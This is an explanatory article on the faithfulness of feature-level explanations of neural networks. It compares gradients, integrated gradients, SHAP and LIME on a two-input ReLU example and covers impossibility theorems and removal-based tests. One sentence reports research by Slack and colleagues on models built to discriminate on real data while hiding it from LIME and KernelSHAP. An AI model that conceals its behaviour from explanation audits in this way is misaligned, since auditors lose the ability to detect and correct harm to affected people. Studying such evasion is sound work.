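# Faithfulness of feature-level explanations of neural network behaviour

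## What a feature-level explanation is and what faithful means

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns an input into an output in a series of steps. It may turn an image into a label, the start of a sentence into a next word, or a loan application into a decision. Training sets the weights from data, so nobody writes down the rule that the network follows. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic acknowledges that the developers of such models do not understand most of how they work.

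A feature-level explanation is a short account of a network's behaviour in terms of features, which are properties of the input or of the network's internal state. For example, "The model refused the loan because of the applicant's short credit history." The explanation leaves out nearly all of the computation. Faithfulness is how accurately the part it includes represents what the network does, or how the network does it.

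### Networks, features and explanations

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) represents a network as a chain of layers. Each layer holds a list of numbers called activations. The activations of layer 0 are the input, each later layer computes its activations by applying a fixed function to those of the layer before it, and the activations of the last layer are the output. Anyone with a copy of the network can record all of these numbers, or overwrite one and continue the computation.

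A very small network is enough to show most of the difficulties. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and a single internal unit h:

h = ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)

f(x1, x2) = 1 − h = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, returns a number unchanged if it is positive and returns 0 otherwise. The unit h measures how far the two inputs fall short of a total of 1, and the network subtracts that shortfall from 1. The output is 0 when both inputs are 0 and reaches 1 when they total 1, whether one input is 1 and the other 0 or both are 0.5. It stays at 1 for any larger total. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, used a network with this behaviour to show how common explanation methods fail once an input's effect has levelled off.

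The simplest features are input variables, such as a pixel, a word or an applicant's income. A feature can also be a named concept, such as "striped" or "sarcastic", which is a property of the input that no single variable captures. Inside the network, a feature is usually a direction in the space of activations, meaning a fixed weighted combination of many units. Joshi and colleagues define a feature more generally as a subspace of the activations (or of some re-coding of them) and treat whether it means anything to a person as an empirical question. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare internal features to subatomic particles because researchers have to posit them and then look for them. An explanation of an agent that acts step by step, such as a game-playing program, may instead use groups of situations that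 share features, such as every position in which the agent has no key.

Explanations also differ in scope. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024), a survey of over 110 explanation methods for language-processing models, separates local explanations, which cover one input or its close neighbourhood, from global ones, which cover the model's reasoning over a range of data. Local explanations often take the form of an attribution, which gives a number for each feature's contribution to the output, or a rationale, which identifies a set of features as the basis of the decision without giving numbers. Generalising from a local explanation to a global one is risky even for a function with two inputs. Lowering x1 to 0 leaves the output of f unchanged at (1, 1) but changes it from 1 to 0 at (1, 0).

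### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can convince its readers and still be wrong about the network. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to people and "faithfulness" for how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. Lyu and colleagues illustrate the difference with two extreme cases. A printout of all the weights would be perfectly faithful but useless to readers. An explanation made by asking people which words they would rely on themselves would seem entirely plausible to them, but it would have nothing to do with the model.

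An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever a classifier is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. People using the system would trust the classifier when the highlights looked sensible, and their results would improve, even though the highlights never showed how the classifier reached its decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject human judgement as a test of faithfulness, since anyone who could tell by looking would not need the explanation. They reject comparison with correct labels because an explanation has to cover the model's mistakes as well as its successes. An explanation that looks absurd may be accurate. Lyu and colleagues point out that if an explanation names "the" and "a" as the decisive words in a film review, the classifier may really depend on those words because of some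 accident of its training data.

Few researchers who test faithfulness define it first. Jacovi and Goldberg reviewed the existing tests and found that they rely on three assumptions, but left it to others to discuss whether those assumptions are true.

The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under this assumption, an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that always make the same predictions. An explanation that can itself make predictions is unfaithful if its predictions differ from the model's. Lyu and colleagues reject the assumption because different sorting algorithms produce the same output through different steps, and it would be odd to require the same explanation for all of them. This objection applies only to the claim that identical predictions imply identical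 reasoning. Identical reasoning does lead to identical predictions, which is enough to reject an explanation whose predictions differ from the model's.

The prediction assumption is that, on similar inputs, a single model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. If this holds, explanations should change little between similar inputs with nearly identical outputs. Lyu and colleagues also doubt this assumption. A classifier might rely on body shape in one cat photograph and ear shape in another, even if the two differ only in fur length. In another example, the two-input network outputs 0.98 at (0.49, 0.49), and the output rises one for one with either input. At (0.51, 0.51) the output is 1, and small changes to the inputs don't affect it. An explanation made of these slopes would be correct at both points, yet it would jump from 1 and 1 to 0 and 0.

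Heat maps, which colour each word or pixel by its importance, rely on the linearity assumption, which is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. Tests that erase the highlighted words to see whether the output changes rely on it too. The contributions are not independent in f, because x1 determines the output when x2 is 0 and has no effect when x2 is 1.

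Because these assumptions are so fragile, researchers could always find a counterexample and call a method unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this unproductive, since an explanation only approximates the model's reasoning and the information it loses must make it wrong on some inputs. They propose grading faithfulness by degree instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict, either by model and task (a method might do well on film reviews and badly on question answering) or by region of the input space. The proposal is still in use, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts it directly from them.

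The argument from lost information probably proves a little less than its proponents suggest. "Add the inputs and cap the total at 1" describes the outputs of f without error. An account of a large network can also be exact about something narrow, such as whether a given feature could ever alter one particular decision. But a short account of everything a large network does will almost certainly have exceptions, so just calling it "unfaithful" tells the reader very little.

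### Same outputs, different steps

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the network, from explanatory faithfulness, where its steps match the network's own. They formally define explanatory faithfulness as how closely the intermediate values in a step-by-step explanation match the activations of a network M, layer by layer, on inputs from a distribution D.

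Two short programs show the difference between reproducing f and explaining it. Program A adds x1 and x2 and caps the total at 1. Program B starts with x1 and adds as much of x2 as fits under the same cap, which gives x1 + min(x2, 1 − x1). Both match f exactly for all inputs between 0 and 1. At (1, 1), however, program B adds nothing from x2, so someone reading its steps would conclude that the whole output came from x1. Swapping x1 and x2 in program B gives an equally accurate program that attributes the whole output to x2. In the network, both inputs enter one unit in the same way, so program B is wrong as an explanation of f even though it is behaviourally faithful on every input.

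Something similar happens in language models. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three mid-sized models and concluded that they represent numbers along a helix and add by manipulating it with a "Clock" algorithm. Lindsey and colleagues found another method in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. A revised version of *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) describes this method as a combination of memorised lookup tables and estimates of rough size, which gets two-digit sums right every time. The explanation "It adds the units, carries the one and adds the tens" would predict those answers perfectly. But it would not help someone predict the effect of changing an internal value, and it could mislead about untested kinds of sums.

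Matching steps is harder to define than matching outputs. Program A never computes the shortfall h, although its running total determines h exactly, so whether its steps match those of f depends on how strictly we define a match. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, object to using layers as the unit of comparison because an engineer can often spread one computation over several layers or combine several computations in one layer. They ask instead that the explanation be detailed enough to reconstruct each component it covers, up to a stated tolerance.

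A deeper worry is that there may be no single set of steps for an explanation to match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network contains one idealised explanation for researchers to uncover. However, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), by Méloux and colleagues, reports experiments on networks small enough to enumerate every candidate explanation. Several different circuits (subsets of a network's components) reproduced the behaviour with zero error, a single circuit admitted several interpretations, and several algorithms aligned perfectly with the same internal values. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds signs of the same thing in language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. The computation itself is still definite, since every activation can be read off, but several higher-level descriptions can fit it, and the usual criteria do not pick out one as correct.

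### What a claim of faithfulness has to specify

The claim that an explanation is faithful is therefore incomplete until one specifies whether it concerns outputs or mechanism, which inputs and changes it covers, whether it holds on average or in the worst case, and how faithfulness is scored.

A claim that an explanation is faithful is easy to misread, even when the model's design guarantees part of the mechanism. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, call the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete" and illustrate this with text classifiers built from two parts. A selector highlights some words, and a predictor decides from those words alone. But the selector may already have reached the decision and encoded it in the highlighting, for example by highlighting the start of the text for one class and the end for another.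 To see whether this was possible, they trained a separate classifier on the pattern of highlighting with all the words removed. On a collection of news stories, it scored between 35 and 42 at guessing the decisions of three such systems, where random guessing scores 25. They do not take this as proof that the predictors used the code, but it does show that knowing the predictor saw only these words is not enough to conclude that their meaning determined the decision.

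In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) extend this point to attributions and rationales in general. A rationale may mean that the output depends on the chosen features, or that those features are enough to support it. Shanklin et al. prove that each of three standard measures can rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order from another of the three. They trace the disagreement to differences in the claim each measure tests, the comparisons it makes and how it combines the results. In their view, no measure is right for every purpose, and the choice must depend on how the explanation will be used.

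Whether an explanation passes a test can depend on the inputs used. Suppose f is explained as max(x1, x2), the larger of its two inputs. This explanation agrees with f at all four corners of the input square, so it passes any test that uses only inputs of 0 and 1. At (0.5, 0.5), however, it gives 0.5 and f gives 1. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes the same problem in language models, where a circuit can match the full model on one input only because two very different functions have the same value there.

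An average error can also hide how badly an explanation fails on its worst inputs. If every point of the square is equally likely, the error of max(x1, x2) averages 1/6, but it can reach 1/2. Researchers usually report the average. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), for example, defines the faithfulness of a circuit as the expected difference between its score and the model's over the inputs of a task. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) instead searched for the inputs on which three published circuits diverged most from the full model. One circuit had no serious failures, and the other two were less robust.

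The choice of score matters in the same way. If the score counts only whether the output reaches 0.5, max(x1, x2) agrees with f on seven-eighths of the square, which sounds considerably better than an error of up to one half. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites a survey by Miller and colleagues which found that faithfulness scores for circuits shift with seemingly trivial choices of method, and so reflect the researcher's decisions as well as the circuit.

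The changes under which the explanation should hold must also be specified. Joshi and colleagues stress that observing a network run supports only claims of correlation. An activation may predict that a chatbot will refuse a request without causing the refusal. Testing for causation requires an intervention, which is a deliberate change to an input or an internal value. Different interventions can give different results. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), removing the same neurons by setting them to zero and by substituting values from other inputs produced results that disagreed completely. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) accordingly defines faithfulness relative to a stated family of interventions and a tolerance. It also requires that training has prepared the model for the altered states, because otherwise a test may measure little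 more than the model's reaction to unfamiliar conditions.

### Which input caused the output?

At (1, 1) the two-input network outputs 1, and which input is responsible seems to depend on what counts as a cause. If a cause is something without which the output would have been different, neither input qualifies, because the output stays at 1 when either one alone is set to 0. The slopes with respect to x1 and x2 are also both 0, so they don't identify either input as a cause. If a cause is something sufficient for the output, each input qualifies, because either one at 1 produces an output of 1 even when the other is 0. The output falls to 0 only when both inputs are set to 0, which suggests that the pair is responsible. An attribution method that measures the change from (0, 0) and divides it equally would assign one half to each input.

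Theorists of causation have long studied a version of this puzzle in which lightning and an arsonist's match each suffice to burn down a forest, and their definitions also disagree about the cause. Halpern's *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) counts both as causes, because the fire would depend on either one if the other were absent. His *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) changes the definition so that the cause is the lightning and the match together. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) applies the modified definition to the same case and assigns each of the two a responsibility of one half.

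At (1, 1), the sum inside the unit is −1, h is 0 and the output is 1. These values describe the whole computation at that input, so examining the network more closely would not decide between these answers. Each answer follows from the formula for f under a different definition of "caused".

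## Scoring the input features behind one decision

Whether x1 was responsible for the output at (1, 1) depends on what counts as a cause. The designer of an attribution method settles this by choosing a definition of "contribution", and the method computes that quantity for every feature. The best-known methods are the gradient, integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME. They do not all give the same scores at (1, 1), although each score is correct by its method's definition.

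Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey these methods and conclude that all of them rely on assumptions. They classify the methods by five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, which reference input to compare with, which path to follow between the reference and the actual input, which altered inputs to try, and what quantity to pass back through the layers. The last choice matters for methods such as Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT, which distributes the change in output layer by layer.

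### Gradients and integrated gradients

The gradient lists a network's slopes, ∂f/∂x1, ∂f/∂x2 and so on, each of which is the rate at which the output changes when one input moves very slightly and the others stay fixed. Computing it takes one forward and one backward pass through the network and requires no comparison input. For the example network, which caps the sum of its inputs at 1, both slopes at (1, 1) are 0.

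Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, regard it as a defect that gradients can give a score of zero to a feature that affects the output. In their example, the one-input network 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 2, but the slope at x = 2 is 0, so the gradient gives x a score of zero. They require scores to satisfy a property they call sensitivity, which means that a feature must get a non-zero score if the input differs from a reference input only in that feature and the two outputs differ.

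Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, defend the gradient. They call a score locally faithful if its sign matches the direction the output moves when the feature changes a little. They prove that any method with guarantees as strong as the gradient's must agree with it in sign. By this definition, a positive score for x1 at (1, 1) would be wrong, because a small change to x1 doesn't change the output there. They accept that a zero score can mislead when the feature matters a little further away, but reply that a smooth model will also have small slopes close to such a point. Their argument covers differentiable classifiers with continuous inputs, so it doesn't apply to words, which are either in a text or not.

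Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, deals with flat regions by looking at the slopes along a whole route. The user picks a baseline x′, such as a black image, and the method follows the straight line from x′ to the actual input x:

IGi(x) = (xi − x′i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xi (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The integral is the average slope for feature i along the line, and the factor in front is the feature's change from baseline to input. With baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the line passes through the points (α, α). The output rises until α reaches 0.5 and then stays flat, so the slope for x1 is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average slope is 0.5 and the change is 1, so x1 scores 0.5, as does x2. For a large network, software approximates the integral by averaging the slope at 20 to 300 points along the line.

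The scores depend heavily on the baseline. With baseline (1, 0), both scores at (1, 1) are 0, because the output is already 1 at the start of the line. A feature that equals its baseline value always scores 0, whatever its importance, because its distance from the baseline is 0. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a medical model that reads a patient's heart rate. A heart rate of 0 is extremely important, but it would score 0 if the baseline were also 0.

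### Shapley values and SHAP

Lloyd Shapley devised his formula in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among the players. To use it on a network, treat the features as players and let v(S) be the output when only the features in the set S are present. With d features in total, the score of feature i is

φi = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random ordering. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in output when feature i joins, over all the orders in which the features could arrive.

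The example network's two inputs, x1 and x2, can be added in two orders. If absent inputs are set to 0, whichever input is added first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each input's average contribution is 0.5. Exact calculation soon becomes impractical because the number of feature sets doubles with each additional feature and passes a million at 20 features.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which applies this formula to a particular v. Most networks cannot run with an input missing, so SHAP defines v(S) as the network's average output given the known values of the features in S. To make the calculation feasible, Lundberg and Lee often assume that the features are independent, which amounts to replacing the missing ones with values drawn at random from the data.

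The two versions can differ widely. Suppose x1 and x2 are always equal, both 0 half the time and both 1 half the time, and a network outputs x1 and never reads x2. At (1, 1), learning that x2 = 1 reveals that x1 = 1, so the first, conditional definition scores the two inputs 0.25 each. If absent features are instead filled in independently, x1 scores 0.5 and x2 scores 0. Sarpong and Commey report that specialists disagree about which to use. Janzing and colleagues recommend independent replacement for almost all purposes, because the conditional version mixes up association with causation. Aas and colleagues prefer the conditional version for risk management, because independent replacement runs the model on combinations of features that never occur. Independent replacement seems better for finding out what the network itself reads, because the conditional version can credit an input the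 network ignores just because it is correlated with one the network uses.

### Fitting a simple formula nearby

LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, needs no access to the network's insides. It describes an input as a list of pieces that can be present or absent, such as the words of a text or patches of an image. It makes many variants by switching off random pieces, runs the network on each one, and gives more weight to variants that resemble the original. Then it looks for a simple formula g that minimises

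Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

Here z is a variant, z′ lists which pieces are present or absent in it, π(z) is its weight, and Ω(g) is a penalty for the complexity of g. Usually g is a weighted sum of a few pieces, and its coefficients are the scores.

For the example network, the variants are the four corners of the square. The output is 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at the other three. If all four count equally, the slope for x1 is the average output with x1 present minus the average with x1 absent, which is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The slope for x2 is the same, and the best fit is g = 0.25 + 0.5x1 + 0.5x2. This fit is off by 0.25 at every corner. At (1, 1) it predicts 1.25, although the network outputs 1, its maximum.

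The scores depend on the choice of weights. Suppose that switching off an input multiplies a variant's weight by w, so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) have weight w and (0, 0) has weight w². The slope for each input is then w/(1 + w), which is 0.5 when w is 1 and 0.2 when w is 0.25. It shrinks towards 0 as the neighbourhood narrows. A user can therefore move the scores from those of integrated gradients towards those of the plain gradient by changing only the width of the neighbourhood.

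Lundberg and Lee found the weights for which this kind of fit returns Shapley values, and named the method KernelSHAP. The weights are infinite for the complete input and for the input with every feature absent, which forces the formula to be exact at both. In the example, the formula is g = 0.5x1 + 0.5x2, which is exact at (0, 0) and (1, 1) but wrong by 0.5 at the other two corners.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no set of image patches can explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", and that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the network is highly nonlinear even close to the input. They suggest measuring the fit's error on the sampled variants and showing it to the user. LIME did help them find a problem in a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The classifier was 94% accurate on held-out data, but LIME traced one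 prediction to words such as "Posting" and "Host". They confirmed the problem in the training data, where "Posting" appeared in 22% of the examples and 99% of those belonged to the "Atheism" class.

A dishonest developer can also exploit methods that query a model on artificial variants of an input. Sarpong and Commey describe how Slack and colleagues built models that discriminate on real data but not on the unnatural inputs that LIME and KernelSHAP generate, so the explanations don't reveal the discrimination.

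| Method | What the score measures | What the user has to choose | Scores at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Effect of a tiny change to one input | Nothing further | 0 and 0 |
| Removing one input | Drop in output when that input alone goes to 0 | Replacement value | 0 and 0 |
| Integrated gradients | Share of the change in output along a path | Baseline (0, 0) | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Shapley values | Average change when the input joins, over all orders | Meaning of absence (here, set to 0) | 0.5 and 0.5 |
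| LIME | Slope of a fitted formula | Variants and their weights (here, equal) | 0.5 and 0.5, intercept 0.25 |

### What the axioms guarantee

Nobody has an answer key for attributions to a real network. Sundararajan and colleagues found that no experiment they could think of would separate a bad method from a misbehaving model or from a model confused by unnatural test inputs. They turned to axioms instead, meaning properties that any reasonable method ought to have. Integrated gradients satisfies all of these:

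- Completeness: the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), the change in output from the baseline.
- Dummy: a feature that the function does not depend on scores 0.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.
- Symmetry: two features that play the same role in the function, and have the same values in the input and the baseline, get the same score.
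- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores.

Lundberg and Lee offer a similar guarantee for SHAP. They require that the scores and a starting value add up to the output (local accuracy), that missing features score 0, and that a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination of features (consistency). They prove that Shapley values are the only additive explanations that meet all three requirements.

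These proofs establish uniqueness only under specific assumptions. The SHAP theorem takes as given a definition of what it means for a feature to be absent, so it covers both conditional and independent SHAP, which define absence differently. Other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims for integrated gradients. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, repaired the result by proving uniqueness from four different sets of axioms, each within a specified class of methods.

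Two methods can also satisfy most of the same axioms and still disagree. For the example network at (1, 1), now with baseline (0.5, 0), integrated gradients gives 1/6 to x1 and 1/3 to x2, because x2 changes twice as much along the line. Shapley values give 1/4 to each, because changing either input alone raises the output to 1. Both pairs add up to 0.5, as completeness requires. The disagreement is more extreme for min(x1, x2) at (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), where integrated gradients credits x1 with the whole output and Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this second example, call preferring one result to the other "somewhat subjective".

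A method that satisfies implementation invariance must give the same scores to programs A and B, which reproduce the example network's outputs by different steps. Its scores can therefore be evidence of how a network's outputs depend on its inputs, but they cannot show the steps the network uses to compute those outputs.

These scores can be weak evidence even of what a network does. The example network, the average (x1 + x2)/2 and the product x1 × x2, which Sarpong and Commey use as their running example, all go from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at (1, 1). All three also treat their inputs alike, so completeness and symmetry force both scores to be 0.5 in each case. But if x1 alone drops to 0, the example network's output does not change, the average falls by 0.5 and the product falls by 1. A loan applicant who learns that income contributed 0.5 to an approval therefore can't tell whether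 a lower income would have made no difference or led to a rejection.

### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that this is not limited to toy functions. The theorems assume that the attribution method is complete and linear, as integrated gradients and SHAP are, and that the class of possible models is moderately rich. In practice, the second assumption means that the class includes functions made of many straight pieces, a condition neural networks easily meet. Under these assumptions, the method can do no better than random guessing when someone uses it to infer how the model behaves. The paper applies this result to three common tasks: describing how the model responds to changes near an input, finding out whether it relies on a spurious feature, and advising a person what to change to get a different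 decision.

A network with a single input illustrates the idea behind the result. Suppose it outputs 0 at the baseline 0 and 1 at the actual input 1. Completeness fixes the score at 1, whether the output is rising, level or falling at the actual input. Averaging over many baselines doesn't solve the problem, because a function with enough pieces can be changed far from the input to give the average any value, while its behaviour near the input stays the same. Adding up such functions, one for each input, extends the problem to models with more inputs. Someone who sees only the score therefore can't distinguish a model that has the behaviour in question from one that lacks it.

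This result shows that a rich class of models includes some on which the scores are useless, but not that any particular trained network is one of them. On a linear model the scores are perfectly informative. Lundberg and Lee show that when the features of such a model are independent, each SHAP value is the feature's weight multiplied by the difference between the feature's value and its average. But someone who needs an attribution usually doesn't know how far the network is from linear, and can't tell from the scores.

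The theorems do not cover the plain gradient, because it is not complete. By definition, the gradient gives the right answer for small enough changes to a feature, but it can't show what would happen if the feature were removed. The more general alternative is to choose a precise question and answer it by running the model. To find out whether any value of x1 between 0 and 1 would alter the decision at (1, 1), one can run the network on (t, 1) for many values of t in that range and observe that the output is always 1. Bilodeau and colleagues report that repeated evaluations of the model can outperform much more complicated attribution methods. These runs take little compute for a credit-scoring model but a lot for a large language model, and each new question needs its own set. Even so, there seems to be little reason to start with an attribution when one has a definite question and access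 to the model.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that additive scores for single features cannot capture some very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It also proves a positive result for scores assigned to groups of features. In the example network, a score of 1 for the pair would correctly predict the effect of removing both inputs, but it would not show that either one is enough. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* proves that transformers, the networks behind most language models, cannot, because of their structure, represent the linear or additive formulas that attribution methods rely on. This rules out an exact match but leaves open how closely such a formula can approximate a transformer around a single input.

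### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation tools at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results conflicted. The researchers then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on criminal-justice records with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. This measure is strict, since moving the bottom word to the top shifts every other word and reduces the agreement to zero, but the criminal-records result does not depend on it.

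The usual reply is that the methods measure different things, so their scores ought to differ. Sarpong and Commey state that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a definition of absence, a baseline, a path and a way of altering inputs. The results of Krishna and colleagues partly support this. On tabular data, the gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. Integrated gradients agreed closely with its crude one-step version, the gradient multiplied by the input. Methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. On images, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which score the same patches, but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which were compared pixel by pixel.

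Even if the methods answer different questions, that explains their disagreement better than it justifies it, because users did not know which question they were asking. Nearly all the data scientists already knew that scores from different methods are not numerically comparable. They wanted to know which features mattered most and in which direction, and the methods disagreed on that too. When Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to a second group of users, 86% of the responses either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or admitted not knowing what to do.

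Sarpong and Commey propose a procedure for such cases. The user first checks that both methods score the same output and the same kind of feature, then compares their baselines and definitions of absence, and then measures how much of the difference comes from sampling error. The difference counts as substantive only if it remains after these checks. They also propose a ten-item checklist for published attributions, which includes the baseline, the treatment of absent features, the number of samples and the known ways the method fails. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains the model so that different methods agree more often. Users then see fewer conflicts, but two methods can agree and both mislead. For example, integrated gradients and Shapley values both give 0.5 at (1, 1), which would mislead anyone who read it as the effect of removing an input.

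Another way to compare methods is to build networks whose workings are known in advance. Lee and colleagues built a collection that includes hand-made networks for the logical operations AND and OR, each with a set of expected scores. Running it exposed an implementation discrepancy in a popular attribution library. They supply no expected scores for logical formulas in general, although every step of the networks for those formulas is known.

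## Testing feature scores by removing features

Lee and colleagues knew the correct feature scores for many of their networks because they had built those networks by hand. For a trained network, nobody knows the correct scores in advance, so researchers test explanations by experiment. They remove some features from the input, run the network again, and compare the change in output with the change the explanation predicted. Different tests often give conflicting results, and a few give the highest ratings to explanations that contain no information.

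### The standard tests

Let s(x) be the output under test, usually the probability that a classifier assigns to its chosen class. In 2020 DeYoung and colleagues proposed two tests for a rationale R:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

A good rationale has a low sufficiency score, because the output should change little when everything else is removed. It also has a high comprehensiveness score, because removing the rationale should lower the output.

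The example network adds x1 and x2 and caps the total at 1. Removing an input here means setting it to 0. At (1, 1), the rationale {x1} has a perfect sufficiency score of 0, because the network still outputs 1 at (1, 0). Its comprehensiveness is also 0, the worst result this network allows, because the output is still 1 at (0, 1). The pair {x1, x2} gets the best result on both tests, but it is the entire input. Keeping the entire input never changes the output, so a sufficiency score means little unless the rationale has to be short.

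Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, is a test for attributions. It treats the scores φ as a prediction. If someone subtracts an amount I from the input, the output should fall by φ · I, which is each feature's score times the change in that feature, added up. Infidelity is the average squared error of this prediction over a chosen distribution of changes:

infidelity = E[(φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²]

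At (1, 1), removing x1 alone or x2 alone leaves the output unchanged, while removing both lowers it by 1. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both give scores of (0.5, 0.5), which predict falls of 0.5, 0.5 and 1 for these three removals. If all three removals count equally, these scores have an infidelity of about 0.17. The gradient's scores of (0, 0) predict no fall for any removal, and their infidelity is about 0.33. The best scores under this weighting are (1/3, 1/3), with an infidelity of 0.11. No method in the previous section produces those scores, and they violate completeness because they add up to only two-thirds of the change in output. If the test removes only one input at a time, the gradient's scores are perfect and (0.5, 0.5) has an infidelity of 0.25.

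Deletion and insertion curves test the order in which an attribution ranks the features. For a deletion curve, the tester removes features one after another, starting with the highest score, and plots the output after each step. If the ranking is good, the output falls early and the area under the curve is small. An insertion curve starts from a blank or blurred input and restores the features in the same order, so a large area is good. A close relative of the deletion curve is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, which averages the loss over L removals:

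AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σ [s(x) − s(x after k removals)], for k = 0 to L

For the example network at (1, 1), the output is 1, 1, 0 under deletion and 0, 1, 1 under insertion. Both areas under the curves are 0.75, which is poor for deletion and good for insertion. For the plain average (x1 + x2)/2, both areas are 0.5. In both networks, either order of the two inputs gives the same areas, so no ranking could improve them. The curves can therefore be used to compare two explanations of the same decision, but an area on its own may reflect the network more than the explanation.

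The last standard test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), comes from Hooker and colleagues. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) describes the procedure. The tester computes an attribution for every training image, overwrites the highest-scoring pixels, and trains a new network with the same structure and starting weights on the altered images. If the attribution method found the important pixels, the new network should be much less accurate. Retraining takes a lot of computation, and the test evaluates only the method as a whole, not individual explanations.

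ROAR can also fail a correct attribution, because it tests a retrained network instead of the original. In the earlier example, the network reads only x1, and x1 and x2 are always equal in the data, so an attribution that gives all the credit to x1 is correct. But after the tester overwrites x1, a new network can learn the task from x2 and lose no accuracy. ROAR measures whether the information in the highlighted features was available elsewhere in the data, not whether the original network used those features.

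### Why the criteria disagree

Shanklin and colleagues proved that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can reverse one another's rankings. Their proof uses a model with four yes-or-no features that has a score of 20 when all four are present. Removing feature 1 alone lowers the score by 12, feature 2 by 3, feature 3 by 2 and feature 4 by 1. They compare three attributions and take the two highest-scoring features of each as its rationale. They compute infidelity only from removals of single features.

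| Scores for features 1 to 4 | Rationale | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution does best on one test. The first predicts every single removal exactly, but it comes last on the other two tests because features 1 and 2 alone give a score of only 1. Keeping only features 1 and 2 is the same operation as removing features 3 and 4, so the same score of 1 counts against the first attribution under sufficiency and in favour of the third under comprehensiveness. The tests disagree even though adding a feature never lowers the model's score.

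Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published tests in a common form and sort them into three groups. The first group checks whether the scores predict or track changes in the output, the second whether disturbing the chosen features changes the output, and the third whether keeping those features preserves it. More careful measurement would not make the groups agree, because each test already computes its own quantity exactly. They advise matching a test to a particular use by asking what the explanation's form, the rules that govern it and its purpose require.

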